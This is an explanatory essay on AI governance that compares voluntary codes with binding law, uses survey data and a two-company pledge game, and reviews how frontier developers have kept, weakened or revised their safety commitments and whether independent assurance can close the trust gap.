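# Voluntary AI codes, binding law and the use of independent assurance to close the trust gap

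## Voluntary codes, binding law and the trust gap

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) make many claims about its safety and reliability. A developer may say that its chatbot refuses to help with weapons, or a vendor may say that its hiring software treats men and women alike. Two kinds of rules are relevant to such claims. Binding law, or hard law, consists of rules that a public authority or court can enforce with penalties, orders or damages. A voluntary code, or soft law, is a published set of commitments or practices that a company chooses to adopt and that carries no legal penalty of its own.

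AI companies have signed many voluntary codes, while binding law has come slowly and unevenly. Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen argued in *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions* that governments were moving too slowly towards an international regime with enforcement powers, and that soft law would have to perform some of its functions in the meantime. This leaves outsiders with promises they cannot enforce and often cannot check. The usual proposal for checking them is assurance, in which someone gathers and judges evidence about a claim so that someone else can rely on it.

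### What makes a rule binding

The line between hard and soft law is less sharp than the definitions suggest. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000), a paper from international relations, describes three features for grading how hard or soft a rule is. They were developed for treaties but apply just as well to a company's promises. *Obligation* is how strongly a rule binds, that is, whether breaking it exposes someone to legal claims and remedies or only to complaint. *Precision* is how clearly the rule specifies the conduct it requires or forbids. *Delegation* is how much authority third parties have to interpret the rule, apply it and settle disputes about it.

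Each feature is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others. The model case of hard law is a statute that caps emissions of a pollutant. It binds everyone in the country, its requirements are unambiguous, and courts and an agency are responsible for applying it.

Precision matters least to whether a rule counts as hard law. Abbott and colleagues point to the Sherman Act, the US antitrust statute, which vaguely bans conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts have spent more than a century defining those words, so the vagueness does little harm. Without courts, it would do a great deal of harm, because the people the rule governs would decide what it means. A promise to "deploy AI responsibly" has this problem if only the company that made it may judge what responsible deployment is.

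The scheme deliberately leaves out how strict a rule is. A declaration with no legal force can contain demands identical to a treaty's. The scheme also leaves out whether anyone obeys the rule. If obedience were part of the definition of hard law, it would be impossible to ask whether hard law changes behaviour. Calling a code "soft" is therefore not in itself a criticism, since a company might comply fully with a demanding voluntary code while a weak statute goes unenforced.

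Soft law can also have serious consequences for those who don't comply, even without a court. Wallach and colleagues count insurers' conditions for coverage as soft law, along with the ethical standards researchers must meet to publish. Loosely worded rules can also become more precise, as when states signed a general convention on the ozone layer in 1985 and added the detailed Montreal Protocol two years later. For AI, BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) describes a less formal route, in which courts, regulators and lawyers use voluntary standards as reference points when judging whether a company behaved reasonably. Its example is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. BBB National Programs runs industry self-regulation schemes, so it has a stake in this argument, and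 it cites no ruling in which a court has used the framework that way.

### Four separate freedoms

A company can be either free or compelled to adopt a rule, to comply with it, to disclose what it did, and to let outsiders check. These four choices are separate, so calling a code voluntary doesn't settle what a company may do.

A company can easily adopt a voluntary code without complying with it. If it tells customers that it follows the code anyway, it is making the sort of claim pursued by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices. The FTC has used consumer protection principles that long predate AI to bring actions over unsubstantiated AI claims, including ones involving the companies DoNotPay and Air AI. Oddly, signatories therefore carry a legal risk that rivals avoid by promising nothing.

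A legislature can require developers to publish a safety policy but let them decide what it contains. It can also set a limit that they must meet without requiring them to publish their results.

A 2026 White House executive order created a voluntary framework for certain frontier developers (companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability). They may give the government limited access to a model for a short period before release, so that officials can evaluate it for national security and cybersecurity. BBB National Programs notes that the order offers no safe harbour, meaning a legal rule that protects a company from some liability or penalty if it meets stated conditions, so developers gain no such protection by taking part.

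"Free" here means free of legal compulsion, though not necessarily of commercial compulsion. If every large customer demands a certificate, a small vendor has no real choice but to get one.

Four common instruments show how these features combine. The simplest is a company's own policy, such as the safety frameworks that many frontier developers publish. These set out the risks a developer tests for and what it will do when a model reaches set levels of danger. The developer writes and interprets its own framework, and can rewrite it. Some frameworks are fairly precise, but a precise threshold is not much use to outsiders if the developer can change it.

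When companies make a pledge to a government, as leading AI companies did to the White House in 2023, officials can complain publicly if a company breaks it, but they cannot take the company to court over the pledge alone. Such pledges also tend to be broad, because several rivals have to be willing to sign the same text.

Abbott and colleagues use technical standards as a typical example of rules that are precise but not binding. A contract can make a standard binding, however. If a hospital's purchase agreement requires the supplier to meet a standard, the hospital can sue if the supplier falls short. The supplier owes this obligation only to the hospital. Patients generally cannot enforce it and may never learn that it exists.

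The European Union's AI Act is a statute near the hard end of the range from soft to hard law. Authorities can fine companies that break it, and courts ultimately decide what it means. Its precision varies. For high-risk systems, the Act calls for an "appropriate level of accuracy", which is closer to the broad standards of the Sherman Act than to a numerical limit such as an emissions cap.

| | Company's own policy | Pledge to a government | Standard in a contract | Statute |
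|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Low | Low | High, but only to the other party | High |
| Precision | Up to the company | Usually low | Usually high | Varies |
| Who interprets and enforces | The company | Nobody with legal power | Courts or arbitrators | Regulators and courts |
| Free not to adopt? | Yes | Yes, under political pressure | Yes, until it signs | No |
| Free not to comply? | Mostly | Mostly | No | No |
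| Free not to disclose? | Yes | Yes | Depends on the contract | Depends on the statute |
| Free to refuse outside checks? | Yes | Yes | Depends on the contract | Depends on the statute |

The word "mostly" allows for consumer protection law. Disclosure and outside checking, in the bottom two rows, are easy to overlook. A statute may leave both to the company's discretion, while a private contract may require them.

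Some arrangements fit none of the four columns. The UK government has set out five non-statutory principles for AI: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and contestability. Computer Weekly's *The AI regulation gap* explains that the government expects existing regulators to interpret these principles within their current powers. The principles are broadly worded and impose only a weak obligation, but each regulator has real authority over its own sector.

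### Assurance, and who does what in it

*Mind the Gap*, a paper from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation, defines assurance as a collection of techniques that "aim to measure the quality, reliability, and trustworthiness" of AI products, services, organisations or professionals. A good result for an organisation does not mean that its product would also get one.

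Assurance involves three roles: the party making a claim, the assessor who checks it, and the party relying on the result. For example, a software firm might claim that its CV-screening tool does not put women at a disadvantage, a laboratory might examine the tool, and a bank thinking of buying it might read the laboratory's report. If the firm examined its own tool, or the bank sent its own staff to do it, the work would still be assurance, but one organisation would be playing two roles. In third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of both the company making the claim and the people relying on the result. The public depends on third-party assessment more than banks do because it has no staff to send to examine the tool.

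People often confuse the terms for an assessor's work. *Testing* means running the system and recording what it does. For example, a laboratory might feed a CV-scoring tool thousands of pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex, and compare the scores. An *audit* is a systematic check of an organisation or system against stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion. An auditor could use those test scores, or could instead use records and interviews to find out whether the firm tests every new version, who signs off the results, and what happened the last time a version failed.

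*Certification* is an assessor's formal statement that a product, organisation or person meets a standard. *Accreditation* is a separate body's formal recognition that the assessor is competent and impartial enough to do this kind of work. A buyer who sees a certificate should ask which standard it refers to, whether it covers the tool or the firm's management procedures, and whether the issuer is accredited. A certificate for management procedures gives the bank no direct evidence of how the tool scores women.

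*Mind the Gap* described this whole apparatus as nascent for AI. Accreditation criteria for assessors were still in development, and methods for assessing systems built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, lagged well behind those for narrower applications.

### Three versions of the trust gap

The trust gap is the difference between what companies claim about their AI and what outsiders have good reason to believe. It varies among outsiders because they have access to different information and have different decisions to make.

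Members of the public can use a chatbot but cannot inspect how its maker trained or tested it. They have no contract worth negotiating, and they hear about most failures from the news, if at all. They can make only broad decisions, such as whether to use AI at all or put up with a hospital or employer using it on them.

A business buyer has more leverage and a narrower question to answer. The bank in the example can ask for documents, run a trial and write terms into the contract. It needs to know whether this tool will work on its own applicants, and a statement of the vendor's values doesn't help it find out. Small buyers and some governments face the same question with much less leverage. Wallach and colleagues observe that not every state can extensively review the AI applications it is considering, and suggest that an international body could tell such states which tools have already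 been tested and certified.

A regulator may have legal power to demand documents but lack the means to judge them. Wallach and colleagues describe policymakers as working in an information vacuum or depending on research by the corporations that lead AI deployment and answer to shareholders. A regulator also has to show that a company met or broke a stated rule, so it needs more than the impression of good faith that may satisfy a customer.

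BBB National Programs distinguishes between review and accountability. Review lets government and industry exchange information and identify risks. Accountability usually requires standards, independent evaluation and some way to compare a company's conduct with its commitments. Under the 2026 executive order, officials may learn a great deal from early access to a model without having an agreed standard for the developer to meet, although agencies could add one as they implement the order.

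One piece of evidence will rarely serve all these audiences. A long technical evaluation may meet a regulator's needs but be unreadable for nearly everyone else, while a seal on a website is easy to understand but lacks the detail a regulator needs.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's attitude towards a system or company, whereas trustworthiness is a property of the system or company itself. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to an AI system because one expects it to work well, for example by relying on its output or giving it personal data. In answer to separate questions, 58% of respondents said they regarded AI systems as trustworthy, but only 46% were willing to trust them. An opinion survey cannot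 measure whether the systems deserve that trust.

If trust in an AI system rises but its trustworthiness does not, people hand over decisions and data they would otherwise have held back, so the same fault does more damage. The company also faces less pressure from wary customers to fix it. Louise McCormack, an AI consultant at the identity-verification company Daon, told Computer Weekly that voluntary principles risk "ethical hollowing", in which companies put the appearance of responsibility ahead of real safeguards. Over-reliance is already common. In the Melbourne study, two in three employees said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and over half said AI had led them to make mistakes at work.

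Too little trust also does harm, for example when a hospital turns down a diagnostic tool that would have caught more cancers. The aim is for trust to rise and fall with the evidence, which is why the definition of the trust gap refers to good reasons rather than opinions. A company can narrow the gap by giving outsiders better evidence or by claiming less, but not by advertising better.

Trust in AI appears to depend fairly little on knowledge of the rules that govern it. Gillespie and colleagues modelled what predicts trust and found that the strongest predictor was a belief that current rules are adequate, combined with confidence that organisations using AI will act in the public interest. Its coefficient was 0.62, against 0.23 for expected benefits and −0.08 for concern about risks. Yet 83% of respondents were not aware of any law, regulation or policy on AI in their own country, while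 43% rated the existing rules and safeguards as adequate. On these averages, at least a quarter of the sample rated rules they did not know about as adequate. If the link is causal, which a single survey cannot establish, a government could raise trust just by giving the impression that it is regulating AI adequately.

### What people tell pollsters

The same study is the broadest survey of opinion on these questions. The Melbourne team surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries, just over a thousand in each, between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. It matched nearly all the national samples to official figures for age, gender and region. The trust question read "How willing are you to trust AI", followed by a particular application or AI in general. Overall, 46% were willing, 35% were unwilling and 19% were neither. Willingness ranged from 79% in Nigeria to 25% in Finland, and was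 higher in emerging economies (57%) than in advanced ones (39%). In the 17 countries that the team had also surveyed in 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, trust had mostly fallen.

Newer US figures measure trust in AI companies more than in AI systems. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of adults from September, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies and 3% had a lot. Gallup (2026) found that the share of adults under 30 with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly had dropped from 30% to 20% in a year.

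Support for AI regulation is high nearly everywhere. Across the 47 countries, 70% agreed that regulation "is needed", and support had not changed since 2022 in the 17 countries with earlier data. Support may be rising in the US. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in October 66% wanted more regulation, up six points from the previous December, and 12% wanted less. Navigator is a progressive polling project, but it found majorities for more regulation among Republicans and independents as well as Democrats.

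Public support for independent assurance is weaker than the headline average suggests. Gillespie and colleagues asked people whether they "would be more willing to trust an AI system" under each of eight conditions, and on average 83% agreed. The condition closest to third-party assessment, that the system "is assured by an independent third party", scored lowest, at 74%. The other seven scored between 82% and 86%, and included a right to keep one's data out of the system, monitoring for accuracy, a human who can override the output, and laws that govern responsible use. KPMG, which sells assurance services, helped to fund the study, but the university team ran the research independently, and a bias in favour of outside assessors would be likely to produce a high score for third-party assurance, not the lowest.

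American polls seem at first to contradict it. When Gallup asked in 2025 who should test AI systems for safety before release, 72% chose independent experts, 48% the government and 37% the company itself. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a July survey of 1,690 adults, 89% backed independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment. Quinnipiac found that 86% favoured requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". This is stronger evidence than most because the question mentions a drawback.

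But these are different questions, because people can prefer an outside tester to the company's own staff and still care more about being able to opt out. "Assured by an independent third party" is also industry jargon that some respondents may not have understood.

Voluntary schemes may not close the trust gap. Quinnipiac asked about *requiring* companies to meet standards, and 80% of Verasight's respondents wanted the federal government to have authority to block a risky system. Neither result shows that a check a company arranges for itself would reassure anybody. Verasight also asked about regulations that the industry drafts, and 43% thought such rules mainly serve the companies, while 9% thought they mainly protect the public. An assurance scheme that the industry helped shape may well meet the same suspicion.

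These answers measure stated willingness, which differs from what people do with AI. In the Melbourne study, 66% used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it. Of the employees who never used it at work, only 12% gave distrust as a reason; most said that it was no help or that their job didn't call for it. In the 17 countries with earlier data, use at work rose from 54% to 67% over the same two years in which trust mostly fell. People who trust AI more do use it more (a correlation of 0.48). But respondents who said a safeguard would make them more willing to trust AI didn't have to weigh it against a price or a rival product without the safeguard. To find out whether an independent check changes behaviour, a researcher would have to watch people or purchasing departments choose between products that differ only in whether an assessor had examined them.

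## Why voluntary codes are hard to enforce

The usual case against voluntary codes is about incentives, and it doesn't assume that companies sign in bad faith. It has five premises:

1. Companies write the terms themselves, or negotiate them.
2. The terms are vague.
3. Nobody monitors compliance.
4. Breaking a promise costs a company little.
5. When one company keeps its word, its rivals gain.

If all five premises are true, a company has good reason to break a code even if it sincerely wants everyone to follow it. The evidence is much stronger for some premises than for others.

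### A two-company example

Suppose two AI developers, A and B, both pledge to let outside experts test every new model for three months before release. Testing takes time and money, but both companies would prefer a market where everyone does it. The invented payoffs below combine profit with whatever else each company cares about. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B keeps the pledge | B breaks the pledge |
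|---|---|---|
| A keeps the pledge | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A breaks the pledge | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps the pledge, A gets 3 by keeping it too and 4 by releasing early and taking B's customers. If B breaks it, A gets 1 by keeping it and 2 by breaking it. B's payoffs are the same, so each gains 1 by breaking the pledge, whatever the other does. In this prisoner's dilemma, both break the pledge and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each by keeping it.

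Suppose that outsiders detect a breach with probability p, and that a detected breach costs the company L in lost customers, fines or anything else. A company that breaks the pledge then earns an average of 4 − pL if the other company keeps it and 2 − pL if the other company doesn't. Keeping the pledge is the better choice only when pL is greater than 1. If outsiders catch one breach in five, L has to be more than 5, which is more than either company can earn anywhere in the table, but if they catch nine in ten, a loss of 1.2 is enough.

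A voluntary code alone leaves both the chance of detecting a breach (p) and the loss if caught (L) small, because it provides no inspector to raise p and no penalty to raise L. Since the two are multiplied, a large rise in one achieves little while the other stays close to zero.

Real developers release models several times a year, so they can also discipline each other over time. If A catches B breaking the pledge, A can abandon it too, and B then gets 2 in every later round instead of 3. Suppose a company values each round at a fraction d of the one before, and its rival detects a breach with probability p. Breaking the pledge gains the company 1 now and loses it, on average, p × d/(1 − d) later. Even with no outside penalty, it does at least as well by keeping the pledge if d × (1 + p) is at least 1. That requires a d of at least 0.5 when detection is certain, and about 0.83 when a rival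 notices one breach in five. A company that expects the next year to decide who wins the market probably won't value the future that highly. With ten rivals instead of two, abandoning the pledge also punishes the companies that kept it.

### Who writes the terms

Frontier developers write their own safety frameworks. Governments have more influence over pledges, but they can only get terms that companies will sign. According to Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, officials and executives negotiated the 2023 White House commitments without public deliberation or legislation. A non-profit, the Ditchley Foundation, drafted one of the newest codes, the ten Dumfries House Principles of December 2026, but the agreement still took two months of negotiation, according to LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

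The premise is less true of soft law in general. In Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant of Arizona State University describe their database of 634 AI soft-law programmes published between 2001 and 2019. Public bodies created 36% of them.

A code written by industry is not necessarily bad. Hadfield and Freedman point out in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* that AI companies hold technical knowledge that governments lack. They object that the company choosing the rule also has to follow it, and that the public has no say.

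The effect is visible in the terms that companies leave out. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, with a median of 18%. A framework that combined the best terms any company had offered on each criterion would have scored 54%, so developers had together shown that they could write a much stronger framework than any of them had adopted. Some of the strongest terms came from companies outside the leading group, which may find ambitious promises easier to make because their models are less likely to trigger them.

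These are scores for documents. A company with a thin framework may be careful in practice, and the reverse is also possible.

### What the terms require

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. They promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable", and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) calls this a strong pre-commitment. The wording is strong, but each company chooses its own thresholds and decides whether a model has reached them. The commitments also require risk assessments before and during training only "as appropriate".

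The frameworks that followed often use this language. Stelling and colleagues found that most developers use phrases such as "may consider" for their most important decisions, including whether to pause development. All twelve scored below 25% on defining, in terms an outsider could check, how much risk they would accept. OpenAI's framework leaves every final decision to its leadership, including whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards. A company can almost never be caught breaking a promise that it "may consider" something, so this wording pushes p towards zero even before monitoring begins.

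Some companies have made their voluntary commitments vaguer over time. In February 2025 xAI promised to have outside teams attack its safeguards to find weaknesses, and to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases. By August it had dropped the first commitment and changed the second to "we may notify". Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI that substantially speeds up AI research, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. Its next version mentions only "historical rates", and replaces the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". Stelling and colleagues allow that such changes may reflect learning, and that a company might tighten its practice while loosening its text. But neither company gave clear reasons, so outsiders can't tell whether that happened here.

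One reasonable defence of vague terms is that nobody yet knows how to write precise ones. Anthropic (2026) argues this from experience in a post explaining why it rewrote its own framework. The company had set capability thresholds in advance and found them far more ambiguous than it expected. Once its models could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and those results were also ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies ended.

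Scientific uncertainty explains why a company might struggle to define a dangerous level of biological skill, but not why xAI changed "immediately" to "may". A company can promise to make a phone call despite that uncertainty.

### Scoring the White House commitments

In 2023 the White House secured eight commitments from leading AI companies. Seven companies signed in July and eight in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They agreed to:

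- test their models by attacking them, known as red-teaming
- share information about risks with each other and with governments
- protect model weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy a model
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help people to identify AI-generated audio and images
- report publicly on what their models can and can't do
- research risks to society
- apply AI to society's greatest challenges

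Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, made the first comprehensive check on whether the companies had kept their commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the original text. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every indicator, using only what the companies had published about themselves by 31 December 2024 and excluding leaks and press reports. The two agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team then settled the rest.

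The wording was a core source of the disagreement. In one passage, companies "commit generally to" empowering their trust and safety teams, advancing privacy and protecting children, among other things. Careful readers can easily disagree about whether a company has done enough to meet that commitment. The scope was also odd, because the July text covered only models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, and the September text covered only those more powerful than the signatory's own best. The team still scored each company's flagship model.

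The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, took the top six places and averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten.

Scores varied even more between commitments. Protecting model weights had the lowest average, 17%, with eleven of the 16 companies scoring zero and none getting full marks. Rewarding outsiders for reporting flaws averaged 34%, which is surprising because outsiders need to know about a reward scheme for it to work. The highest average, 92% for identifying AI-generated content, is somewhat inflated because companies that made no audio or images could satisfy the indicators without doing anything. The eight companies that did make them averaged 84%.

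A score of zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept its promise, which doesn't prove that the company broke it. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a company could have honoured the other seven in private. This matters most for model weights, because a detailed account of a company's defences might help a thief. But some disclosure must be possible, since for each security indicator, at least one company published enough to earn the point.

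A point doesn't prove compliance either, because the evidence came from the companies themselves and the team gave credit for fairly modest steps. Meta's partnerships with child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. All the companies earned the point for reporting their models' capabilities, which they have commercial reasons to do anyway. The study also can't show what companies would have done without the pledge. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' existing practices were closer to the text.

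Seventeen months after the first companies signed, researchers who had reviewed hundreds of documents could confirm that the companies had kept about half of their promises. The companies may have kept others, but the White House had created no mechanism to monitor the rest or tell the public about it.

### Who is watching

Most codes seem to share this omission. Of the 634 programmes in Gutierrez and Marchant's database, only about 30% publicly mentioned any mechanism for enforcement or implementation. Even that figure is generous, because it includes internal committees and procedures as well as checks by outsiders. Some programmes may have had mechanisms they didn't publicise, but undisclosed mechanisms do little to reassure outsiders. The count also ends in 2019, before any of the main codes for frontier developers appeared.

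The Seoul commitments were easier to check, because the signatories promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and anyone can see whether a document exists. According to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a tally by the AI evaluation non-profit METR, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework at around that time. Six had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's document was about AI that runs on its devices.

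The deadline had little further effect. In November 2025, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* still counted eight of the 20 that had not kept the promise. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts grades nine leading developers, found that Zhipu (now Z.ai) had no published framework. The panel criticised the company for leaving safety strategy to government guidance.

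Twelve out of 20 is a poor result for the promise that was easiest to check and among the least demanding to keep. It is much harder to find out whether companies follow the frameworks they publish. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that this often remains unclear. It names Anthropic and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, as having promised to commission outside reviews. More such reviews may be coming, since the signatories of a September 2026 White House accord have agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

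Academics and non-profits monitor voluntary codes with some persistence. Because they work from public documents, they can catch a missing framework or a reworded promise, but they will usually miss a test that a company skipped without saying so.

### What a broken promise costs

Defenders of voluntary codes reply that a company can lose a great deal without facing a regulator. The obvious loss is reputation, which Hadfield and Freedman consider self-regulation's only real enforcement. Freedman heads Fathom, which promotes licensed independent verifiers, so he has an interest in finding self-regulation inadequate.

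By mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause if their models came close to a danger line. Reviewers said this had undermined safety frameworks across the board. Yet the same four companies took the top four places in the institute's index, and Anthropic kept the C+ it had received the previous winter. The index covers 37 indicators, so one broken pledge can't move a grade far. But the rankings do show a weakness in reputation as a penalty, because a company loses little standing relative to its main rivals if they retreat too. Losing the public's trust may not be much of a threat either, since three in four American adults already tell pollsters that they have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

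Staff can put more immediate pressure on a company. Skilled researchers are hard to replace, and many joined partly because of what their company said about safety. Anthropic reports that its framework worked as intended inside the company, by making safeguards a requirement for launching a model and pushing teams to finish them sooner. In their frameworks, Anthropic and Microsoft also promise staff an anonymous channel for reporting breaches and protection from retaliation, but most of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored contain little or nothing of the kind. The Future of Life Institute criticises Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which discourages former staff from speaking out.

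Employees have limited power to enforce a voluntary code by threatening to resign. In 2024 OpenAI dissolved its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI far more capable than people, and senior safety researchers left. Rost notes that these events triggered no accountability mechanism. Resignations embarrass a company, but they also remove the employees most likely to object next time.

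A buyer could give a developer's safety framework more force than a voluntary commitment has by making it a term of the purchase contract and adding a right to see the test records. A breach would then be more likely to be detected and would cost the developer more. The Regulatory Review's *Procurement as an AI Governance Change Agent* (2022) treats purchasing as a way to give soft-law standards some effect. But contract damages generally compensate the buyer for its own losses. Frontier frameworks deal mainly with catastrophes such as a biological weapons attack, and most of the victims would have no contract with anyone involved.

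Insurers could help enforce voluntary codes by requiring developers to comply before covering them. Marchant, in *“Soft Law” Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, counts insurers among the bodies that can enforce codes indirectly. But Hadfield and Freedman argue that insurers can't price AI risks until the law makes clear who is liable for them. If they are right, insurers can't take on this role until then.

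That leaves the law against deceptive claims, which lets the FTC act when a company says something that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and that matters to their choices. A developer that advertises outside testing of every model, and then skips it for one, could well meet that definition. Privacy enforcement offers an encouraging precedent. Many websites published privacy policies that no general federal law required, and the FTC treated broken promises in them as deception. Facebook accepted an order in one such case in 2012, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

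The Facebook case also shows how slow the remedy can be, because the large penalty came only after a second round of violations. Safety pledges pose further problems. A promise about the future is harder to challenge than a false statement of fact, particularly if the company openly changes its policy before acting against it. A pledge made to officials may never have influenced a consumer, and a company that promised only to "consider" testing is unlikely to have misled anyone by not testing. Deception law therefore works best against precise public claims, which gives cautious companies a reason to leave such claims out of future pledges.

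### Competition and Anthropic's revised pledge

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It was built on if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would adopt stricter safeguards, or pause development and deployment if it couldn't. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. It also moved some stronger measures, including security good enough to stop foreign states from stealing model weights, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

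The company's main reason is the problem in the two-company example. In the current version of its policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also says that some of the higher safeguards may be impossible for any company to achieve alone, and that the US government has shown little interest in safety rules that would bind everyone.

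Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". It gave up the pledge because it expected pressure, not because a pause had harmed it.

The pledge had also been less binding than many readers thought, and Anthropic didn't correct them. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point to a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. They already doubted that the company would ever pause, and on balance they prefer an honest revision to a promise it wouldn't keep. They note that the old rules also gave Anthropic an incentive to decide that a model had not reached a threshold, since admitting that it had could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

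They worried that a company could now release a model without adequate safeguards and probably avoid the public scandal this would have caused under the pledge, by publishing a report that calls the risk unacceptable but justifies the release. They also feared that other companies would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. All four leading developers have retreated from their commitments, but the retreat began before the revision, so it doesn't clearly confirm this fear. Google DeepMind had already added a provision in 2025 that lets it weigh how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models. Stelling and colleagues warn that if one company lowers its standards, such comparisons lower the baseline for everyone else.

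Companies can keep some promises despite competition. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced the safeguards that its policy required for models that might help with chemical or biological weapons, including filters on what users ask and what the model answers. It didn't wait for rivals, says the cost was reasonable, and kept those safeguards in the new version of the policy. According to the Future of Life Institute, it also refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model, because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. In the two-company example, a company always gains 1 by breaking the pledge. In practice the gain depends on how expensive the promise is, and a company will keep some safeguards whatever its rivals do, because they are cheap enough or matter enough to it. The promises at risk are the expensive ones, which tend to concern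 the most dangerous models.

Anthropic has replaced some of what it dropped with conditional promises, which apply when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. These promises resemble the repeated version of the example, in which each company keeps the pledge as long as the other does. They have the same weakness, because Anthropic needs a way to know what its competitors are doing.

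### Codes as trial runs for law

Another reply is that codes are hard to enforce but still useful for trying out rules before legislators make them binding. The signatories of the White House commitments, for example, meant to follow them only until regulation covered the same issues. Safety frameworks are an even better example. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy, and California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI have since made them a requirement in some form. Anthropic counts this as one of its policy's successes, and legislators probably could not have required such documents so soon if no company had written one.

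(Hadfield and Freedman warn that codes can also weaken political support for legislation.)

Turning a code into law changes the calculation in the example. Under SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own published framework, so L now includes a legal penalty. That fine is small for a company of this size. It is also legally unclear what counts as a violation, and a developer can reduce its risk of being fined by promising less in its framework.

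Companies can also keep their legal duties and their ambitions in separate documents. Anthropic uses a Frontier Compliance Framework to help meet its statutory obligations, while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. Outsiders may have to find out which document contains a promise before they know whether they can hold the company to it.

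## Why binding law comes late

Voluntary codes may be hard to enforce, but defenders of soft law argue that binding law comes too late to govern AI alone. AI changes faster than legislatures act. Legislators also know less about it than the companies they want to regulate, and any detailed rules they write soon go out of date. A national law applies only within the country's borders, while the companies operate worldwide. On this view, a country that relies on law alone will spend years without rules for the technology.

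This mismatch is usually called the pacing problem. In the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), Gary Marchant describes it as a fast-developing technology affecting society too quickly for governments to protect people through laws and regulations. He accepts that hard law might be better in principle, but thinks it is irresponsible to wait for it. He cites discussions he took part in during the mid-2000s, where some people insisted that only hard law could govern nanotechnology. Fifteen years later, the United States still had no hard law written for it.

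The example is weaker than it looks. Fifteen years is plenty of time to pass a statute, so Congress's slowness can't be the whole explanation. Old, general laws can also sometimes cover a new technology. In 2017, the US Environmental Protection Agency used a 1976 chemicals statute to make companies report on nanoscale materials.

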